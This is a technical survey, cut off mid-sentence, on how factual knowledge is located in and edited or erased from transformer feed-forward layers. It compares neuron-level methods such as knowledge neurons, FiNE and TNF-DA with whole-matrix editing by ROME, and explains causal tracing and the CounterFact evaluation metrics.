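# Editing and Erasing Facts in Transformer Feed-Forward Layers: Must the Change Be Made Neuron by Neuron?

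## How a language model recalls a fact, and what it means to edit or erase one

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing a trained language model's weights so that it gives a different answer about one fact and otherwise behaves as before. Knowledge erasure, which many papers call unlearning, aims to leave the model without the answer. Researchers want these methods because facts go out of date, models pick up errors and hazardous material during training, and retraining a large model to fix one fact is far too expensive. The methods are also of scientific interest, because if changing one small part of a network changes one fact, that looks like evidence about how the network holds facts.

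A standard example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

### From the prompt to "Seattle"

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. Each token gets a vector of numbers, and that vector passes through the model's layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer contains two modules, and each module adds a vector of its own:

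$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position, $l$ is the layer, $a$ is what the attention module adds and $m$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. At any depth, the vector is the starting vector plus everything the modules have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Seattle" should score highest.

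Attention moves information from one position to another. The example needs this because the model predicts the next word at "downtown", three positions after the building's name ends. The model also needs attention to recognize the name. The token "le" could end many words, so the vectors at "Space" and "Need" must contribute to the vector at "le" before anything at that position can identify a tower in Seattle.

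The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) works on each position separately:

$$m = W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, h)$$

The input $h$ is the residual stream at one position, after attention has added its output. $W_{in}$ expands $h$ into a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function $f$ acts on each number of this vector separately; a common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The output matrix, $W_{out}$, then shrinks the result back to the original length. The formula leaves out a normalisation step and some constant terms.

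Each number in the long middle vector belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. Neuron $i$ has one row of $W_{in}$, its incoming weights $u_i$, and one column of $W_{out}$, its outgoing weights $w_i$. Written neuron by neuron, the same formula becomes a sum:

$$m = \sum_i a_i w_i, \qquad a_i = f(u_i \cdot h)$$

A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the input determines that multiple, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons in newer models process their input in a more complicated way. In the "gated" design of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, each neuron has two incoming vectors. Its activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative as well as positive. The outgoing column works as before.

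### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but for some years most research focused on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied the feed-forward layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They noticed that the formula above is almost the same as that of a neural memory, an older design that matches an input against stored "keys" and returns a weighted sum of the corresponding "values". On this reading, a neuron's incoming weights are a key and its outgoing weights are the value. They wanted to find out what these memories contained.

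Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten neurons per layer at random, 160 in all. They ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 10 to statements that someone or something is part of a group, and one in layer 16 to passages about television shows. Word-level patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and patterns of topic or meaning became more common in higher layers.

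The outgoing side gave a weaker result. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's outgoing vector by the matrix that turns vectors into word scores, which shows the word that the neuron promotes most. They compared it with the word that actually came next in the neuron's strongest trigger text. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. Higher up the match rate rose to 3.5%. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so there is certainly a signal, but this is a long way from a lookup table: more than 96% of neurons fail the test even in the best layer. (The authors point out that the lower layers may simply not use the same coordinates as the output, in which case the test says little about them.)

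"Ends with *substitutes*" is a pattern in text, not a fact about the world, and the experiment did not test whether any neuron stored a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Single neurons also did not usually determine a layer's output. On 4,000 new pieces of text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the word that the layer as a whole promoted most was different from the top word of every neuron in it. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, the target word was a common one such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and predicting such words requires little factual knowledge.

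The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also suggests that some neurons may be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature is a direction in activation or weight space, found by a decomposition method, that stands for one concept. A feature can combine many neurons, and there can be more features than neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* focused on a set of 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

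Meng and colleagues kept the terms "key" and "value" but applied them to the layer as a whole. The key is the pattern of activations across all the layer's neurons, $k = f(W_{in} h)$, and the value is the vector that the layer adds in response, $v = W_{out} k$. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) compare the two readings in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*. A layer has exactly as many keys as neurons when each neuron has its own key, but infinitely many when any pattern of activations across the layer is a key. Editing research mostly uses the whole-layer sense, as does this report from here on unless otherwise noted. Both senses are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.

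### Replacing, erasing and suppressing

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$, for example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). They prompt the model with the subject and relation and check whether it supplies the object. The triple is a label for this behaviour, and the network does not necessarily contain an item that matches it.

A correct answer may depend on more than the subject. When Benz and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to GPT-2 XL's residual stream for the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 3. They suspect a shortcut from "downtown" to "Seattle", because "Seattle" no longer appeared that early when they reworded the prompt so that it didn't end in "downtown".

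Interventions on a fact come in three kinds, and discussions often blur them.

Replacing an object means changing the weights so that the model answers with a new object $o^*$, such as Paris, where it used to answer Seattle. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual specification, which is that the edited model should assign high probability to $o^*$ on the prompt and its unrelated behaviour should stay the same.

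Erasing a fact also changes the weights, but no new object replaces the old one. The model might continue with Portland, something vague or nonsense, and any of these counts as not answering Seattle. Success is harder to establish than for a replacement, because a tester has to confirm that no prompt makes the model answer Seattle, not just that it now answers Paris.

Suppressing an activation does not change the weights. The experimenter sets a neuron's activation to zero while the model runs and observes the effect on the output, as Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* Ending the intervention restores the original model. If $a_i$ is zero, the term $a_i w_i$ vanishes, as it would if someone had deleted the column $w_i$. Suppressing a neuron at every position of every input is therefore equivalent to erasing it. Suppressing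 it on one prompt shows only what the neuron contributed to that prompt, so it may have other uses in the model.

### How to tell whether an edit worked

It is easy to make a model output "Paris" after one particular sentence about the Space Needle, but hard to change the fact across different wordings while leaving other facts intact. Researchers score edits with three measures. Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit, generalization is success on rewordings of that prompt, and specificity is the share of similar subjects that keep their correct answers. In this example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

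Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to test all three. Each of its 21,919 records gives a false statement to insert, because a model might already have partly learned a true one. According to the appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), each record starts from a true triple in ParaRel, an existing collection of facts with several hand-written phrasings for each relation. The false object comes from other triples with the same relation, so a city replaces a city. One phrasing serves as the editing prompt and two others test generalization. To test specificity, each record also includes ten prompts about other subjects that share the true object, found by querying the database WikiData. If the edit concerns the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris, these subjects might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.

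The choice of close neighbours matters a great deal. An older benchmark, zsRE, tests specificity on a randomly chosen unrelated fact. Seven editors that Meng and colleagues tested on it all scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% for the untouched model, so the scores were hardly any use for separating careful edits from destructive ones. On CounterFact's neighbours, eight editors applied to the same model scored between 5.5% and 75.4%.

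CounterFact counts an edit as effective if the new object is more probable than the original correct one, $P[o^*] > P[o^c]$. Paris only has to be more probable than Seattle; it doesn't have to be the model's actual output. For neighbours, the correct result is $P[o^c] > P[o^*]$. GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% on efficacy before any edit, because it already ranks the false answer above the true one for more than a fifth of the records. Its specificity starts at 78.1%, so an editor that scores 75% there has done little damage. Meng and colleagues also combine the three scores into a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. An editor that made the model answer "Paris" to everything would get full marks for efficacy and generalization, but its specificity would be near zero, and so would its overall score.

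These measures don't cover everything a person would expect from a changed fact, and Niu and colleagues add two tests. The symmetry test checks whether, if the capital of Canada is now Rome, Rome is also the capital of Canada. The synonym test checks whether an edit about treating a "toothache" carries over to "tooth pain". The measures are also not well suited to erasure, since without a new object there is no $P[o^*]$ to compare.

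Researchers still regularly use CounterFact and its scores. Liu and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on it, with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the older GPT-J as their main models. These are small by 2026 standards, and much of the evidence about editing comes from models of this size or smaller.

### The question of grain

In the model that Geva and colleagues examined, the output matrix of a single feed-forward layer has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. Someone who wants to edit one fact there could change a few columns, the whole matrix, or individual weights scattered across it. Each option corresponds to a different view of what a fact is. In the knowledge-neuron view, a few neurons express the fact, and each neuron has its own column. The editing method ROME treats the fact as an association between one key and one value, which the entire matrix holds jointly.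 Work on weight masks looks for a scattered set of single weights, which need not line up with neurons. Only the first view implies that a fact must be edited neuron by neuron.

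## The view that a few neurons express a fact

If a feed-forward layer is a memory and each neuron is one slot in it, a fact might occupy only a few slots. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for those slots in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is __", whereas GPT-2 continues a text. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so a search for the neurons behind "Dublin" has 36,864 candidates.

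### Finding the neurons

Dai and colleagues scored every neuron for its contribution to the right answer on a given prompt. Let $\bar a_i$ be the neuron's normal activation at the blank, and let $P_x(a)$ be the probability of the right answer on prompt $x$ when the experimenter holds that activation at the value $a$. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

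The derivative measures how far the probability moves when the activation changes slightly. Its value at the normal activation can mislead. If the model is already almost certain of "Dublin", a small nudge makes little difference, even to a neuron that did much to produce the certainty. The integral therefore starts from a silent neuron ($\alpha = 0$) and adds up the effect on the way to the normal activation ($\alpha = 1$). This technique, called integrated gradients, comes from earlier work on explaining neural networks. In practice they replaced the integral with a sum of 20 steps:

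$$\mathrm{Attr}_i \approx \frac{\bar a_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar a_i\right)}{\partial a_i}$$

For a single neuron, the exact integral equals $P_x(\bar a_i) - P_x(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability falls when only that neuron is switched off. Gradients save time when many neurons are scaled together, because a single backward pass then gives the derivatives for all of them, but each neuron's score becomes its share of a joint effect. The search took 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts.

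Dai and colleagues then applied two filters. The first kept only neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. Some of these neurons score highly for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as responding to a certain phrase or to the grammar of the sentence. The second filter was meant to remove them by comparing rewordings, since a neuron that expresses the fact should score highly however the question is worded. The prompts came from ParaRel, which has 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 phrasings per relation. They first required a neuron to pass the first filter in 70% of a fact's prompts. For each relation, they then adjusted this threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

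The procedure found 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. It was designed to find between two and five, so this figure does not measure how many neurons a fact needs.

Two facts with the same relation had 1.23 knowledge neurons in common on average, and two facts with different relations had 0.09. A cruder method, which ranked neurons by their activation, picked 3.96 neurons per fact, of which 2.85 were shared by two facts with the same relation and 1.92 by two facts with different relations. So the attribution score finds neurons that are fairly specific to a relation. They are less specific to a fact, since nearly a third of a fact's neurons are also picked for another fact with the same relation.

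### Turning the neurons down and up

When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29.03% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to the neurons picked by the cruder method changed the probability by less than 1.5% in either case.

These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would drop to about 35%, and BERT might well still answer "Dublin". The method also selects neurons for their influence on this probability, so the direction of the effect is partly a result of the selection. The experiment shows that the selection works, which is a weaker result than showing that the fact is in those neurons.

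A test on new text gives stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues used the Bing search engine to collect 210,217 texts that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and blanked out the object. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, against 0.019 on texts with only the subject and −0.018 on random ones. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland (5.77), but not to a tourist text that only mentioned both names (−0.30). The published examples cover only three facts, but in those the neurons seem to respond to the relation as well as the names.

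### Rewriting and deleting columns in BERT

To update a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the outgoing weights of its knowledge neurons, after dropping any neuron that 10% or more of the facts with the same relation also used. For each remaining neuron they subtracted the word embedding of the old answer, $t$, from its column in the output matrix and added eight times the embedding of the new one, $t'$:

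$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - t + 8t'$$

The edit is meant to make a neuron that pushed the model towards "Dublin" push it towards another city. In a test on ten facts per relation, the old answer stopped being the model's top prediction in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4%. Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave figures of 4.7% and 0%.

A success rate of 34.4% is low for an editing method, and they called the experiment a proof of concept. The comparison with random neurons may be less decisive than it looks, because those neurons may have scored zero simply by being nearly inactive on the prompt. A neuron adds its column multiplied by its activation, so changing the column by a vector of fixed size has almost no effect when the activation is close to zero.

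Their erasure experiment removed whole relations, such as everyone's place of birth. They found the 20 neurons that turned up most often across a relation's facts and set those neurons' columns to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when the model gives the right answers little probability. A perplexity of 28 corresponds to choosing among 28 equally likely words.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations | Rise on that relation | Rise on other relations |
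|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 | 141.2% | 10.1% |

The damage is clearly concentrated on the intended relation, which is impressive for 20 columns out of 36,864. It is less clear that the relation was erased. BERT's perplexity on places of birth was already 1,450 before the edit, so there was little knowledge to remove. Its perplexity was lowest on citizenship, where it rose only from 28 to 38, so much of the model's knowledge of citizenship must have survived.

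### Larger effects in GPT-style models

Better evidence that a few neurons matter came from models that generate text. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) scored each neuron, without using gradients, by how much adding its output to the residual stream raises the log probability of the right answer. For each sentence, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring of Llama-7B's 352,256 feed-forward neurons, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%.

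They also treated columns in the attention modules as neurons. Zeroing the top 200 of those together with the top 100 feed-forward neurons cut the probability by 99.6%, while zeroing 300 random ones cut it by about 0.1%. On figures like these, it is hard to deny that a model's answer to a particular prompt runs through a very small part of the network. (They chose the neurons separately for each sentence, though, without requiring them to matter in other wordings.)

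Yu and Ananiadou also looked for "query neurons", which sit in earlier layers and help to activate the neurons that promote the answer. Few of the query neurons had any recognisable link to the answer, but zeroing 1,000 of them cut the answer's probability by 95%. If silencing either group destroys the answer, we cannot tell from silencing alone which group holds the fact.

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) found pairs of neurons in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT that can substitute for each other. Suppressing either one barely affected the answer, but suppressing both lowered its probability substantially. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons. They searched only for pairs, because checking every subset of $n$ neurons takes on the order of $2^n$ tests, so larger groups of substitutes could easily exist. This makes facts harder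 to erase, because a neuron that looks irrelevant when tested alone can still be enough to keep the fact available.

Attribution scores do not always find neurons that support the answer, either. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' method to one layer of a language model, on 20 prompts. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average, and several of the same neurons came up for nearly every prompt. Niu and colleagues argue more broadly that such neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

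### FiNE: a few columns, written by optimisation

The update in BERT added fixed amounts of two word vectors. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiNE (fine-grained neuron-level knowledge editing), which also changes a few columns but uses an optimiser to work out what to write into them.

ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers and can insert many facts at once, both attach the new fact to the subject. Pan and colleagues started from the argument that such an edit depends too little on the relation, so it can affect any question about the subject. In one example, they changed the official language of the Soviet Union from Russian to Galician in LLaMA-2. When they then asked for the capital, the model edited with ROME answered A Coruña, a city in Galicia, while the model edited with FiNE still answered Moscow.

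CounterFact's specificity score does not detect this error, because its neighbouring prompts change the subject and keep the relation. Pan and colleagues used a benchmark called KnowEdit, whose corresponding prompts are mostly about other properties of the same subject. In the three datasets they took from it, at most 0.9% of these prompts change the subject.

FiNE first looks for the neurons that promote the old answer. If $t$ is a token of that answer and $e_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix that scores it, the contribution of neuron $i$ is

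$$c_{i,t} = a_i\,(e_t \cdot w_i)$$

This follows because the residual stream is a sum. The model's final score for "Tokyo" is also a sum, apart from a normalisation step, and $c_{i,t}$ is the neuron's own term in it. The formula leaves out the neuron's indirect effect through changes to the input of later layers. FiNE ranks the neurons of all layers except the last three and takes the top five for each token of the old answer, or about 20 neurons per fact.

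It then adds a vector $z_i$ to the column of each chosen neuron. An optimiser adjusts these vectors to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P[o^* \mid s, r] + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{KL} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{pen}$$

The first term rewards the new answer. $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ penalises changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt, and $\mathcal{L}_{pen}$ penalises repeating the new answer ("Los Angeles Los Angeles Los Angeles"). The coefficients are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$. The process stops after 50 steps, or earlier if the new answer reaches a probability of 90%. In LLaMA-2 7B, the method changes about 97,000 weights, while ROME changes 45 million.

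The next table shows results for LLaMA-3 8B on a dataset of false facts drawn from WikiData. PMET refines MEMIT, and "knowledge neurons" is the BERT method applied to the newer model. The last row repeats FiNE with neurons chosen at random.

| Method | New answer given (%) | Also under other names for the subject (%) | Subject's other properties intact (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1 | 23.1 | – | 607.1 |
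| Knowledge neurons | 17.1 | 18.1 | 82.6 | 593.7 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 | 591.4 |
| MEMIT | 99.1 | 72.6 | 39.5 | 570.1 |
| PMET | 96.0 | 54.6 | 60.6 | 596.2 |
| FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 567.1 |
| FiNE, random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 | 556.9 |

The knowledge-neuron method practically never inserts the new fact, so its 82.6% is meaningless, because an edit that has no effect can't do any harm. FiNE preserves the subject's other properties much better than ROME and MEMIT in all five models that Pan and colleagues tested. However, it reduces fluency, a measure that drops when a model's text becomes repetitive. When Pan and colleagues allowed FiNE to edit the last three layers too, fluency fell sharply to 411.3. None of the editors taught the model much about what follows logically from a new fact. FiNE scored 22.4% on that test, compared with 21.7% for the unedited model.

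These scores do not show whether editing the chosen neurons also changes facts about other people. One edit changes the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu, a Malaysian state. In GPT-J, the top neuron for this edit most strongly promotes "Delhi", "Bhar" and "Gujarat". It seems to be a neuron for India in general, with no special link to Hegde, and is presumably active for many other Indians as well. Asking the edited model about the citizenship of other Indian actors would test for this problem. KnowEdit includes almost no such questions, so the comparison covers a known weakness of ROME but mostly leaves out the expected weakness of neuron edits.

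### Does it matter which neurons one edits?

In *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (AAAI 2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues added random noise to a whole prompt, restored one neuron at a time to its normal activation, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. About 1% of neurons made a notable contribution, and these neurons overlapped heavily between facts. In GPT-2 small, the most common of these neurons for a given relation appeared in 99% of the facts with that relation. Some neurons also contributed to relations with similar meanings, such as "created by" and "developed by".

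Because of this overlap, editing one fact's neurons risks changing neighbouring facts. Zhou and colleagues' method, TNF-DA, trains only the weights of the important 1% and adds training prompts with the same relation but other subjects, on which the model has to keep its old predictions. On 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, specificity was 79.42%. When they replaced the extra prompts with ones that ignored the relation, specificity fell to 56.89%. So a neuron edit can leave facts about similar subjects unchanged, but it needs explicit training to do so.

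Both groups also repeated their edits with random neurons. For TNF-DA, efficacy hardly changed, at 94.46%, but generalization fell from 87.21% to 66.01% and specificity from 79.42% to 32.14%. Almost any 1% of the neurons can apparently hold the new answer, but choosing them at random does far more damage to other facts.

FiNE worked surprisingly well even with random neurons. LLaMA-3 gave the new answer every time, and GPT-J did in 85.6% of cases. These edits also preserved the subject's other properties about twice as often as ROME did (84.1% against 41.9% in LLaMA-3, and 85.0% against 37.4% in GPT-J). Most of FiNE's advantage on this measure therefore cannot come from choosing the right neurons. It may come from changing so few weights or from how the optimiser writes the edit, but the experiments don't separate the two. Choosing neurons well mainly helps the new fact carry over to other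 names for the subject, where GPT-J scored 90.6% with chosen neurons and 60.8% with random ones.

Editing random neurons never worked in BERT, and the optimiser most likely explains the difference. Unlike a fixed formula, it can adjust the edit until even a weakly active set of neurons produces the new answer.

### Enough, necessary or best

In a sense, every edit to an output matrix is a neuron-level edit, because each weight in the matrix belongs to some neuron's column. The claim that one should intervene on neurons is therefore informative only if it means changing a few columns and leaving the rest alone. It could still mean that changing a few columns is enough to change a fact, that it is necessary, or that it works better than the alternatives.

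FiNE shows that changing a few neurons is enough to replace an answer: about 20 columns suffice in models of up to 13 billion parameters, the largest that Pan and colleagues tried. Most of the literature also interprets the view this way. Dai and colleagues wrote that one *can* affect certain facts by changing very few neurons, and Niu and colleagues summarise the thesis they criticise in similar terms. The evidence that changing a few neurons is enough to erase a fact is much weaker. It rests on perplexities that rose by between a third and one and a half times, and substitute neurons may still express a fact after the obvious ones are removed.

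None of these works claims in general that an edit *must* go through particular neurons. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, come closest. They test whether editing a fact, such as Mark Trumbo's sport, also changes the answers to questions that take two or more steps, such as which country his sport comes from. They report that their experiments confirm the "necessity" of editing both the layers with important query neurons and the layers whose neurons promote the answer. But their method uses neuron scores only to choose layers, and then rewrites whole output matrices with PMET. "Necessity" here also means that results get worse without a component. When they skipped the three most important query layers in GPT-J, accuracy fell from 46.45% to 38.78%, still marginally better than MEMIT's 38.58%.

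Otherwise, the necessity reading is an inference from localization results. If zeroing 300 neurons wipes out an answer, the unedited model needs those neurons to produce that answer. It doesn't follow that a new answer has to go into them, because an editor can write it anywhere that has enough influence on the output. ROME does so without singling out any neurons, and FiNE does so with neurons picked at random. The necessity reading is therefore false, at least for replacing an answer.

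Whether neuron edits are best depends on which other facts the edit should leave unchanged. FiNE clearly beats ROME when the test questions concern other properties of the same subject. ROME has a slight lead when they concern similar subjects. On the CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 90.99 overall and TNF-DA 87.65, with nearly equal specificity and better generalization for ROME. These scores are for facts edited one at a time, whereas newer methods such as *SCAN* (2026), which also locates facts more finely than by layer, are tested on a thousand edits in a row.

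## The view that a fact is a pair of vectors held by the whole matrix

ROME (rank-one model editing) treats the output matrix of one feed-forward layer as a single memory and changes the whole matrix so that one key produces a different value, rather than choosing neurons to edit as FiNE does. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced ROME and causal tracing, the experiment used to decide which layer to edit and at which word.

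### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model works normally, and the experimenter records the residual-stream vector at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of "Space", "Need" and "le". This obscures most of the information about which building the prompt names, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely. The third run begins with the same noise, but the experimenter restores the recorded clean vector at one position and one layer, then lets the computation continue. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried much of the missing information.

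Write $P[o]$, $P_*[o]$ and $P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}[o]$ for the probability of the right answer in the three runs. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of restoring the vector $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. For each prompt, they drew noise ten times, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

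Restoring a vector helped in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model reads its answer from there. The other was a new discovery: the last token of the subject ("le" in this example), in the middle layers. The indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15, so a single vector brought back almost half of what the noise had destroyed. (An appendix says that restoring this vector raised the probability to 15.0%, which would be an effect of only 6.5 points. The two figures don't seem to match.)

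They then restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention modules separately. Restoring a single module had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. For feed-forward layers at the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, with the ten layers centred on layer 17. For attention at the same token, it was only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The feed-forward effect appears only over a stretch of layers, so the common claim that tracing "finds the layer" where a fact sits is too strong.

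To test the role of the feed-forward layers at the last subject token, Meng and colleagues again restored a clean vector there, but froze that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Clean vectors in the lowest layers now hardly helped, while clean vectors higher up helped about as much as before. Freezing attention produced no such change. These results fit the view that the early vector identifies the subject, the middle feed-forward layers add the model's stored information about it, and the later vector already contains that information.

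"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesizes that each middle feed-forward layer receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of that subject. These outputs would add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers would copy the sum to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, which is why its method edits just one.

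Some facts don't follow the average pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and restoring the vector at "Electric" did little. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame". In both cases the model seems to have determined the answer before it reached the end of the name.

### Tracing in other models

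In GPT-J, attention in the first few layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) examined this with the freezing test in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the follow-up that introduced MEMIT. Freezing attention made little difference, but freezing the feed-forward layers made a large one. They concluded that the early attention probably just recognises the subject's name and that the feed-forward layers recall the fact.

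Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found a similar pattern but interpreted it in the opposite way. They repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models matched the original result, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention had a larger effect than restoring the feed-forward layers. As before, freezing early attention changed little. They took this to mean that the freezing test had failed and switched to a harsher one, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Zeroing attention had the larger effect, and they concluded that these models store facts mainly in early attention.

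The harsher test, knocking out early attention, doesn't settle the question because it would destroy the answer on either account. A model that can't combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into one name can't look up anything about the Space Needle, wherever the facts are stored.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and found that early attention contributed there too, but less than the feed-forward layers. Their main subject was diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order and can use the whole text at once. These models are a good test of the original result because in GPT the last subject token is the first position where the whole name is available, which makes it a natural place to look up a fact. A diffusion model has the whole name available at every position, yet tracing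 pointed to the same place, the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token. The peaks were lower and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both kinds of model recalled equally well.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, each with its own output matrix. A router sends each token to a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested whether the effect of such a layer comes from a single expert. They restored outputs at the end of the prompt, so their results apply to the position where the model produces the answer, not to the subject's name. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the layer's average effect. In Mixtral,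 which uses 2 of 8, the expert they singled out helped less than the other active one, and only the pair together stood out from other pairs. So when tracing identifies a layer, the relevant part may be one expert's matrix or several.

### From tracing to an edit

Tracing shows which activations matter, but an edit has to change weights. ROME connects the two using the linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. A matrix $W$ can store pairs of vectors, each made up of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, so that $Wk_i \approx v_i$. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 numbers, one per neuron, and a value has 1,600, so the output matrix of a single layer contains about 10.2 million weights. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and those of $V$ are the values, the best memory is the $W$ that minimises the squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$.

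To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME uses a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes $W$ to a new matrix $\hat W$ so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues made this change at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the feed-forward effect.

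The key is the pattern of neuron activations at "le". This pattern depends partly on the words before the name, so ROME puts various random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$ and takes the average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

GPT-2 XL generates these prefixes. The paper's main text describes 50, each 2 to 10 tokens long, but its appendix describes 20, ten with 5 tokens and ten with 10. The exact number seems to matter little. Using 60 prefixes left the overall CounterFact score at 89.2, while using none lowered it to 86.1.

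The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris" to the later layers. An optimiser finds one by trial. It replaces the layer's output at "le" with a candidate vector $z$, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts $z$ to reduce

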